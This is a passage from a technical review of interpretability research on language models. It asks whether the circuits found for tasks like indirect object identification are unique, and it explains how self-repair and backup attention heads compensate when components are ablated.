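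The paper lists several interpretability methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, including circuit searches on toy models. It recommends comparing each finding with what the same method gives on randomised versions of the model. Twenty such versions can be enough, because if the trained model does better than all of them, the result is significant at p = 1/21, or about 4.8%. Randomising a single block of the model can also show where in the network a finding first appears, and using a partly trained copy can show when in training it does.

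The main experiments from Chen and colleagues all use trained models. A suitable control would run the same search on a randomly initialised GPT-2 small, with the same penalties and roughly 1,000 edges. The search would need the correct name as its target, since the random model has no useful answers to imitate. The control should also test the masks on names and templates that the search hadn't seen, because a mask could otherwise succeed by memorising particular names.

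The random model's sheaves seem unlikely to also get about 99% of new prompts right. To favour a name that the search has never seen, the network has to turn the vector it reads for that name into a higher score for the same name, and random heads haven't been trained to do that. If the random model's sheaves did work that well, we could learn very little from the accuracy of the trained model's sheaves. But they would be a better baseline for overlap than random sets of edges, because they would also have to connect the input to the output.

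Even if the random model failed, the search could still be producing some of the variety. Training gives a model many useful parts, such as heads that copy names and heads that suppress them, and a mask could combine these parts in ways that the intact model doesn't. A second control could test for this by searching for a behaviour the trained model doesn't have. For example, the search could reward "John" instead of "Mary" on the standard prompts, where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name less than 1% of the time. If it found equally small and accurate sheaves for "John", we should be much more doubtful that the "Mary" sheaves describe what the model does. Such sheaves might not be hard to find, because removing just two edges of the three-edge path makes the full model choose the wrong name on most prompts.

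### Does a circuit belong to its task?

If a model uses a circuit for a task, the circuit should recur across prompts, and removing it should hurt performance on that task more than on unrelated ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task that involves copying a colour from the prompt, and two sets of school science questions.

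For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the units of the model by importance and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. The specificity gap is

accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when removing another task's circuit.

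They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two ranking methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a different signal that runs backwards through the network.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
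| Median consistency | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific but inconsistent, because most of the neurons that matter for one prompt don't recur across the task.

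The MLP blocks explain much of the poor specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, they make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A circuit with a tenth of the model's components can reach that share only by including nearly every MLP block. Of the 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, 14 were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks do general work that every task needs, such as turning words into useful internal representations. So even a component that is essential to IOI and appears in every IOI circuit may not help explain how the model picks the name.

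For most tasks, removing the components that a task's circuit did not share with another task's circuit did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the task itself. Addition was an exception. Removing the components that its circuit did not share with the other task's circuit made the models lose 95% of their accuracy on addition but an average of 25% on the other tasks.

Few neurons recur, but removing those that do lowered accuracy by about 51 percentage points more than removing the same number of random neurons. On IOI, however, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Redundancy could explain this, or the ranking might have missed the neurons that matter.

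These results make both high and low overlap harder to interpret. Many of the nodes shared by Chen and colleagues' IOI sheaves could be general-purpose parts with no special role in IOI, and so could the edges that appear in every sheaf. Removing those edges and testing the model on unrelated tasks would show whether they are specific to IOI. Low overlap is ambiguous too, because even two prompts from the same task can have few important neurons in common.

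The ranking method mattered as much as the size of the units. With heads and MLP blocks as units, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 23%, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an IoU of 56%. Low overlap between circuits from different methods is therefore very weak evidence that a model has several mechanisms. This problem doesn't affect the sheaves, because the same method found all of them.

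## What do exhaustive counts and outright removals show?

A search with a learned mask returns one circuit per run, so it can't show how many others exist, and it may have assembled that circuit rather than found it. If a network, or part of one, is small enough, researchers can avoid these problems by testing every subset of its components. In a full-size model, they can instead delete one circuit and search what is left for another.

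### Every circuit in a toy network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 2×3 + 3×3 + 3×1 = 18 connections, and so at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and called it perfect if it made no errors. This network had 85 perfect circuits, and another with the same layout had 59.

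Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. Interpreting a neuron here means choosing a cutoff that splits its values into 0 and 1, then seeing which logic gate results. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A cutoff of 0.2 makes the neuron an OR gate, and a cutoff of 0.6 makes it an AND gate. These choices multiply across neurons, so the 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total.

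Many of these interpretations differ only in how they label the same signals. In the network with 59 circuits, for example, Méloux and colleagues list two algorithms for XOR, "at least one input, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". Both use the same neurons, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. The 85 circuits are therefore more relevant to redundancy than the 45,543 interpretations.

The count of 85 can't be the product of a biased search, because it was exhaustive. But it is less impressive than it sounds. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit with random outputs would get all four right one time in 16. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit also produces a new circuit that is counted separately. And only three connections reach the output, so at most three of the 85 circuits can be completely separate from each other.

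The same problem affects a larger example, a network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in its last few layers, which have 21 connections, and found 3,209 that worked. Each becomes a working circuit for the full network when joined to all the earlier layers. But these full circuits all share the earlier layers' 117,120 connections, so any two have an IoU of more than 99.9%.

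Further experiments covered many networks trained on different gates, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts are lower bounds, because only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network were tested. Larger networks had more interpretations. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates, which suggests that some of the alternatives depend on spare capacity. Some randomly initialised networks happened to compute a gate, and these also had several explanations, so multiple explanations can arise without training.

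It is unclear how much of this carries over to transformers. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. Chen and colleagues object that circuits in these toy networks differ in kind from circuits built on the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Those models do have more than one circuit for copying, but the circuits share most of what they need. The toy networks are good evidence that faithfulness alone doesn't single out one circuit, but only weak evidence that the alternative circuits overlap little.

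### All the subsets of twelve neurons

Exhaustive testing is also possible in a language model if it is limited to a few units. The interpretability company Goodfire had earlier removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons didn't have this effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz selected groups of 12 MLP neurons in four smaller models and tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group, changing signals only at the last token of the prompt.

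In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two lettered options. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin, the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one, by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. For eight of the ten questions, the group contained two separate subsets that each had about half of the group's full effect. The subsets were not redundant, because the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly and each subset contributed its own part of the total.

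Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Zeroing them therefore removed a constant that the model relies on, with no sign that it removed anything specific to Paris. Sheaves have to supply such constants themselves. If different sets of edges can supply the same constant, that could explain some of the variety among the IOI sheaves, though Edge Pruning also found low overlap when using interchange ablation.

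The other experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the values of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. An answer counts as flipped if "Simba" then has a higher logit than "Scar".

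| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by either of two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. The smallest subset that flipped an answer contained one to eight neurons, depending on the model and the question.

Separate subsets were more common when the model's original answer led by a smaller margin. Among the answers that the full group flipped, two separate subsets could each flip the answer in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, so these figures are exploratory.

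Arithmetic alone should produce some pattern like this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 0.5 logits. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. If the effects add up and all shift the margin in the same direction, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only if the full group shifts the margin by more than twice its original size. The median shift was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the original margin, depending on the model, so for Llama and Gemma, at least two questions each had separate flipping subsets without meeting this condition. For those questions, either the neurons' effects partly duplicate each other or some neurons in the group shift the margin in the opposite direction.

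If changing either of two subsets is enough to lose the right answer, "Scar", then that answer depends on both, so the subsets aren't redundant circuits for it. They behave like an OR gate for "Simba" and an AND gate for "Scar". An alternative circuit would have to produce "Scar" with the rest of the model disabled, which Yavuz did not test.

Part of the effect is also just disruption, since copying in values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Yavuz judged the separate subsets by comparing two logits, without checking what the model would write. Still, the study shows that a large change from removing or replacing a group of neurons is poor evidence that the model needs the whole group.

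### Counting attention heads

Exhaustive counts of attention heads are evidence against many faithful circuits. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) covers six language models with 144 heads each. It counts a set of heads as sufficient if its interchange accuracy is above 90%. Interchange accuracy is roughly how often swapping in the heads' signals from another prompt changes the answer as it should. In every model, the smallest sufficient set was unique among the candidate heads. In five models trained from different random seeds, that set was a pair, and no other pair among all 144 heads was sufficient (144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs in total).

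This is good evidence that these models don't spread the behaviour evenly over many heads. A behaviour that is spread evenly, like the ten-component sum, has many smallest sets of the same size. But the test can't rule out duplicate heads. If two heads each copied the same name to the output, only swapping both would change the answer reliably, so they would look like a unique sufficient pair. Heads are also a coarse unit, and many different sets of edges could connect the same two heads to the rest of the model.

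*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) hints at more variety at the level of single predictions. It searches for small sets of components that are enough to predict one token while the rest of the text is processed normally. The search found a sufficient set for 89% of predictions when it started from a carefully chosen set of components and for 85% when it started from a random one, with a median size of six in both cases. One would expect this if most predictions had many sufficient sets. But the search also repairs and trims its starting set, so different starting points could lead to the same components.

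Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build redundancy into their definition of a circuit. They look for the smallest set of heads from which any ten can restore the performance lost when the whole set is removed. Their search in Gemma-9B used a very loose standard, requiring ten heads to recover only a quarter of the loss and trying only ten random subsets at each step. They measured performance by training a classifier on the model's final layer, so the model didn't have to give the right answer itself.

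### Several heads writing the same answer

None of these counts shows whether a model normally uses several routes at once. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for simultaneous routes in Llama 2 7B as it wrote out its reasoning about imaginary creatures. In one example, the question contains "Lempuses are tumpuses" and "Max is a lempus". The model repeats both facts and then begins "Max is a", which it should complete with "tumpus".

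Dutta and colleagues converted each head's output directly into logits to see which token it promoted most. At each of ten reasoning steps, several heads promoted the right answer, all in the second half of the network. They then traced the answer from these heads back along different routes to the question, to sentences the model had just written, and to the worked examples at the start of the prompt, where the same word could have a different role.

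This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing separate routes that are active together, since nobody had to disable one route to reveal another. However, before tracing the routes, Dutta and colleagues had replaced the signals of 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads with averages, depending on the step. The reduced model still correctly answered at least 88% of the questions the full model got right, but removing so many heads could have activated backups.

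They conclude that the routes implement different algorithms, but heads that read from different sentences could all be doing the same kind of copying. They also didn't test whether any route is enough on its own. One could test this by editing the model's written reasoning to read "Lempuses are rompuses" while leaving the question unchanged. If both routes work independently, "tumpus" and "rompus" should both get high logits.

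Dutta and colleagues contrasted Llama 2 with GPT-2, which they took to have a unique algorithm for IOI. The many IOI sheaves found since make that contrast much less certain.

### Deleting a circuit and searching again

The strongest evidence against spare circuits comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026), which studied prompts whose verb determines whether a person or a thing should come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. The paper's score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus that of more than 400 nouns for things and events.

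They used EAP-IG to rank the edges in four models. They ran each model on the "flooded" prompt, replacing the signals on the top-ranked edges with those from the "inspected" prompt. The circuit was the smallest top-ranked set they tested that recovered at least 85% of the difference in score between the two prompts. Circuits found from different samples of prompts had an IoU of 80% to 100%.

Next, they deleted every edge in the circuit and repeated the search on the same prompts. In a separate test, they deleted only the 20 top-ranked edges. The table gives the share of the score difference recovered in each case. The last column shows the share the full model keeps when it loses the 20 edges and the search is not repeated.

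| Model | Original circuit | Best new circuit after deleting the original | Best new circuit after deleting 20 edges | Full model without the 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86.2% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.1% | 0.02% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.9% | 0.007% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 85.6% | 0.003% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The 20 edges were also unusually important. Punzo and colleagues removed other sets of 20 high-ranking edges, and the most damaging removal still left the models with 58% to 74% of the score difference. They conclude that the circuit isn't one of many equivalent sets of edges.

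They caution that a backup might need a different objective, different prompts or a much larger set of edges, and that their circuits shouldn't be read as complete or unique descriptions of what the models do. But if any of these models had a second, completely separate circuit of similar size and quality, this search would have had a good chance of finding it.

However, the second search adds less evidence than it seems to. After the 20 edges are removed, the best new circuit recovers about as much as the whole remaining model. A smaller circuit could do much better only if some of the remaining edges were pushing the model away from the right answer, and the search tried only sets of top-ranked edges. So most of the evidence comes from the damage done by removing the 20 edges.

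Deleting a circuit that meets an 85% standard can delete the redundancy too. In the ten-component sum, such a circuit has nine components, so deleting it leaves one. That component recovers only 10% of the score, although any three components are enough for the right answer. EAP-IG can include a second route in the same circuit if that route's edges also rank highly. In GPT-2 small, the deleted circuit had 3,188 edges by the usual count, more than three times as many as an average IOI sheaf.

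### Why does repulsion succeed where removal fails?

Chen and colleagues found low-overlap sheaves by penalizing edge reuse, whereas Punzo and colleagues found almost nothing after deleting edges. But the two studies also differ in nearly every other respect.

| | Chen and colleagues | Punzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of the earlier circuit | Cost more, but stay available | Deleted |
| Signals outside the circuit | Zero | Taken from a prompt that calls for the opposite answer |
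| What the circuit has to do | Rank one name above another | Recover 85% of a logit difference |
| Search | Gradient descent on a mask | Ranking of individual edges |
| Task | IOI and other narrow tasks | Choosing a person or a thing |

The choice of ablation could greatly affect whether a circuit counts as faithful. Suppose that in the ten-component sum, each component adds 1 for a person after "inspected" and subtracts 1 after "flooded". If three components carry the "inspected" signal and the rest are set to zero, the total is 3, which favours the person, so the three components count as a faithful circuit. If the other seven carry the "flooded" signal instead, the total is 3 − 7 = −4, which favours the thing, so the same three components fail the test.

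The ranking could also matter, because it scores edges one at a time and can miss a set that works only in combination. A learned mask adjusts all the edges together, so it has a better chance of finding such a set.

The most important difference is probably between penalising the reuse of edges and banning it. The two most different IOI sheaves share 96 edges, mostly in the early layers, and deleting the first sheaf would have made all 96 unavailable to the second. When Chen and colleagues banned only the edges of the three-edge path, their search on mixed IOI prompts failed too.

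Alternative circuits could easily depend on the same early edges. The two animacy prompts differ only in the verb, so every route has to start from that word. Punzo and colleagues found that the edge from the input to the first MLP was among the most important, and the three-edge IOI path also begins with it. If the top 20 edges include most of those that carry information about the verb out of the early layers, deleting them would disable every later route, however many there were.

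A combined experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could find one IOI sheaf, delete all of its edges and run the same mask search on the rest. If the search found another accurate sheaf, GPT-2 small would have two sufficient sets of edges that don't overlap. If it failed, they could restore the early edges and search again. If that search succeeded, it would mean that the sheaves share early edges and continue differently from there.

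## What takes over when the main components are removed?

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while tracing the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. When they removed the three main name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the model still gave "Mary" a higher score than the other name, and other heads in the late layers copied "Mary" more strongly. Researchers now call this kind of recovery self-repair. It might explain why one task has so many faithful circuits if it means that a second complete circuit takes over, but a model can also recover from damage without a second circuit.

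Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single prompt template. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows how the attention heads' direct effects changed. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit difference, excluding its influence through later components.

| Heads | Intact model | Without the main name movers | Change |
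|---|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

By these figures, the eight backups supply slightly less than half of the recovery (1.11 out of 2.28), although Gong and colleagues attribute the recovery to them. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, which together oppose "Mary" in the intact model and slightly favour it once the name movers are removed. Much of this change probably comes from the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, which then have less to suppress.

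The main heads and the backups also compensate for each other. Removing only the eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, more than twice the 0.58 expected if the two groups' separate losses added up. Even then, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model gets 71% of the prompts right.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball", and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

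To measure the direct effect, they applied the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into logits, to the layer's output. This shows how much the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. To measure the total effect, they used interchange ablation on the layer and recorded how far the same logit fell.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, so something later in the network must have been making up the difference. Otherwise, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use its output.

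To find out what takes over, they compared the direct effect of every layer before and after an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several MLP layers that lower the top answer's logit in the intact model also lowered it less after the ablation. As in GPT-2 small, one component promoted the answer more and others opposed it less. This recovery occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

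Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap between the two measures into a definition:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of a chosen task, ablating one head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Self-repair occurred when they ablated many of the heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. On some tokens the model made up for none of the loss, and on others the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation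 and follows no simple rule.

### Recovery without a backup

Two of the causes they identified don't require any component to take over the ablated head's job.

One is normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream then counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with no components after it,

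change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without normalisation it would have changed by −0.5, so the 2% change in scale repairs more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor fell on 91% of those tokens with interchange ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

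The final normalisation multiplies the logits for "Mary" and "John" by the same factor, so repair by this route can't change which name scores higher. It can make a logit difference look more robust than it is, but it has no effect on accuracy.

The other cause is called anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component that reads from it subtracts 0.7, leaving 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7, even though nothing in the network has replaced the lost signal.

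Rushing and Nanda traced much of this compensation to individual neurons. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

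The IOI backups differ because they do copy the name. Rushing and Nanda suggest a mechanism for such cases. An early component writes a signal that a name should come next, and several heads can respond to it. The first head to respond supplies the name and cancels the signal, so the later heads do not respond. If a researcher removes that first head, the signal reaches the next one.

Rushing and Nanda give two pieces of evidence for this idea, which they present as speculation. On general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. The backups also began moving names when they were given the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda note that some important heads, including the induction heads that copy repeated sequences, don't seem to have this kind of repair.

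### Finding backups by removing the main heads

If a backup does little in the intact model, how can researchers find it? The proof from Gong and colleagues that a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component also shows what to measure. Let the right answer's score be

q + (1 − q) × b,

where q is 1 while the main component works and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activation, which is always 1. Add a third component n, which also has an activation of 1 but isn't connected to the score. While q is 1, the score is 1 whatever b is. Removing b changes nothing, removing n changes nothing, and the gradient for both is zero. Once q is 0, the score equals b, so removing b costs everything and removing n still costs nothing.

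Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate head twice:

score = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model.

They measure the size of an effect by the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Shifting all the logits by the same amount counts as zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%. If removing a head lowers Mary's logit by d, the effect is 0.8 × 0.2 × d² = 0.16d². If removing the head lowers Mary's logit by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1 after the main heads are gone, its score is 0.16 − 0.0016, or about 0.158. The method doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

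They removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by this score. They judged the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that uses only the intact model. Measuring effects only after the removal scored lower than co-ablation, at 0.758, because it also picks up heads that matter whether or not the name movers are present.

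Measurements of the intact model identify the backup heads better than this comparison suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt gives 0.96. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant and that components are measured one at a time, and the IOI backups aren't perfectly dormant.

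Conditional co-ablation also ranks only four of the eight known backups in its top eight, and six in its top twenty. Gong and colleagues point out that the list of eight may be incomplete. They built a second list without removing anything, by looking for heads that attend to the name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Of the five heads they found, three were known backups and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new.

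A control experiment tested whether any damage of similar size would cause the same heads to take over. It used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, the damage caused by removing them, and how far their removal shifts the output. When these sets were removed instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups are therefore specific to the name movers, at least in this model.

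### How much do the backups repair?

An increase in a head's effect doesn't prove that the head repairs anything, so Gong and colleagues tested this directly. They removed the name movers but froze the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run to keep the backups from responding. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The total is still far smaller than the 2.52 that the name movers contribute directly, which again suggests that other components do much of the repair.

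Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced repair by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight. The top eight from the best intact-model attribution method included none of the known backups, but freezing them reduced repair by 1.36. The loss was 1.62 for another ranking, which was slightly better than conditional co-ablation at finding the known backups but repeatedly put the negative head 10.7 in its top eight. Freezing a negative head prevents its negative effect from weakening, which also counts as lost repair, so a large loss doesn't mean that the frozen heads are backups.

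Gong and colleagues also compared removing the name movers and the eight heads they had chosen with removing the name movers and the known backups. The effects matched only loosely, though they describe the match as close. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, while removing the name movers and the known backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total. The chosen heads were still a measurably better match than random sets of eight, for which the gap was 1.24.

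The eight chosen heads did make the circuit more complete, meaning that it responded more like the full model when the name movers were removed. The response of a circuit without the backups differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads didn't help. For the published IOI circuit, which includes the backups, the difference was 0.30.

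Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared their scores with how much each head repaired in the freezing test, using twelve combinations of prompt format and removed heads. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeating random sequences, and removed the four main induction heads together with ten more. When their method chose the ten, the damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as with ten random heads. However, an attribution method that uses only the intact model did about as well on average (6.9 times, against 6.7). The result shows that many heads share the copying, but not that they start copying only once the main heads are removed.

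### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does not require any component to switch on. In their view, the components that seem to compensate already respond to the main signal in the intact model, each with a fixed strength, and ablation only makes this response visible.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on judging whether a statement is true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the fact they assert, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

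Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a chosen dose:

dose = (core's new value − midpoint) / (half the gap between its two normal values).

Suppose a core neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4 and half the gap is 2. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6, a dose of 0 moves it to 4, which supports neither verdict, and a dose of −1 moves it to 2, its value on the false statement. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2, which does more than remove the signal because it pushes the neuron past its normal value for the opposite answer. If another pair has values of 5 and 3, zero ablation is a dose of −4. Zero ablation can therefore apply very different doses on different prompts, which might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

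At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other units later in the network contribute to the right verdict. Most of these units are single neurons, and the rest are parts of an attention head's or MLP's output. A unit's contribution is the amount by which the margin for the right verdict falls when the unit takes the value it has on the partner statement. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

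contribution = own + slope × dose.

For a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, on true statements, own is −0.40 and the slope is also −0.40:

| Dose on the core | Neuron's contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.40 − 0.40 = −0.80 |
| +½ | −0.40 − 0.20 = −0.60 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.40 |
| −½ | −0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −0.40 + 0.40 = 0 |

This neuron opposes the right verdict over this whole range. Removing the core's signal would raise its contribution by 0.40, but only by making it oppose the verdict less, as in anti-erasure. The rise could be mistaken for a backup. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the neuron at +½ and −½. The new points differed from the line by at most 2.1% of the neuron's full range.

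They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This ratio may not hold for neurons in general, because all the tested units promote or suppress words about truth or falsehood. Across all the units, the lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variation at the two half doses, depending on the model.

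That is good evidence against a sharp threshold below which a component has no effect, but weaker evidence that the response is linear, since a quadratic curve predicted the same points much better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows only that the response is smooth and roughly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and a straight line no longer fits.

The slopes seem to reflect the model itself rather than being created by the ablation. A unit tends to have a steeper slope, positive or negative, when its input weights are more closely aligned with what the core writes. The rank correlation between alignment and steepness is between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. The same units also responded in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

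In Llama, these units could repair only a small part of the damage. All the reliable slopes add up to about 0.10, so reversing the core's signal would release at most about 0.2 logits, while the reversal itself causes a loss of more than 2. In Gemma, a single neuron made up for 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones. So the straight line may describe how these units behave without explaining most of the self-repair that other studies have found.

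### Ten heads in the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on IOI in GPT-2 small. They used two main name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and swapped the two names in the prompt to get the opposite signal. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where changes to the core can reach them. Seven of these ten followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

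Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues class five of the other six heads as backups, including 11.6, one of the two heads that Gong and colleagues newly identified. The sixth is 10.0, the third main name mover, so one of the main heads partly backs up the other two.

Of the other three heads, two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, and the third, 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 was responding to the core through 10.7. When they moved 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became a straight line too.

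One of the two flat heads is 10.6, which Gong and colleagues use as their main example of a dormant backup. Its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. The difference in method may explain the conflict. At a dose of 0, the name movers no longer favour either name, but they still write whatever the two names have in common, which could include a signal that some head has already supplied a name. Zero ablation removes this too, so a head that responds to the absence of any name would be flat in the dose experiment and active under zero ablation. Gong and colleagues also removed 10.0, which Ahmad and colleagues left in place.

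### Dormant or always active?

The IOI backup heads already favour "Mary" in the intact model, and on average they attend to that name almost six times as strongly as other heads do.

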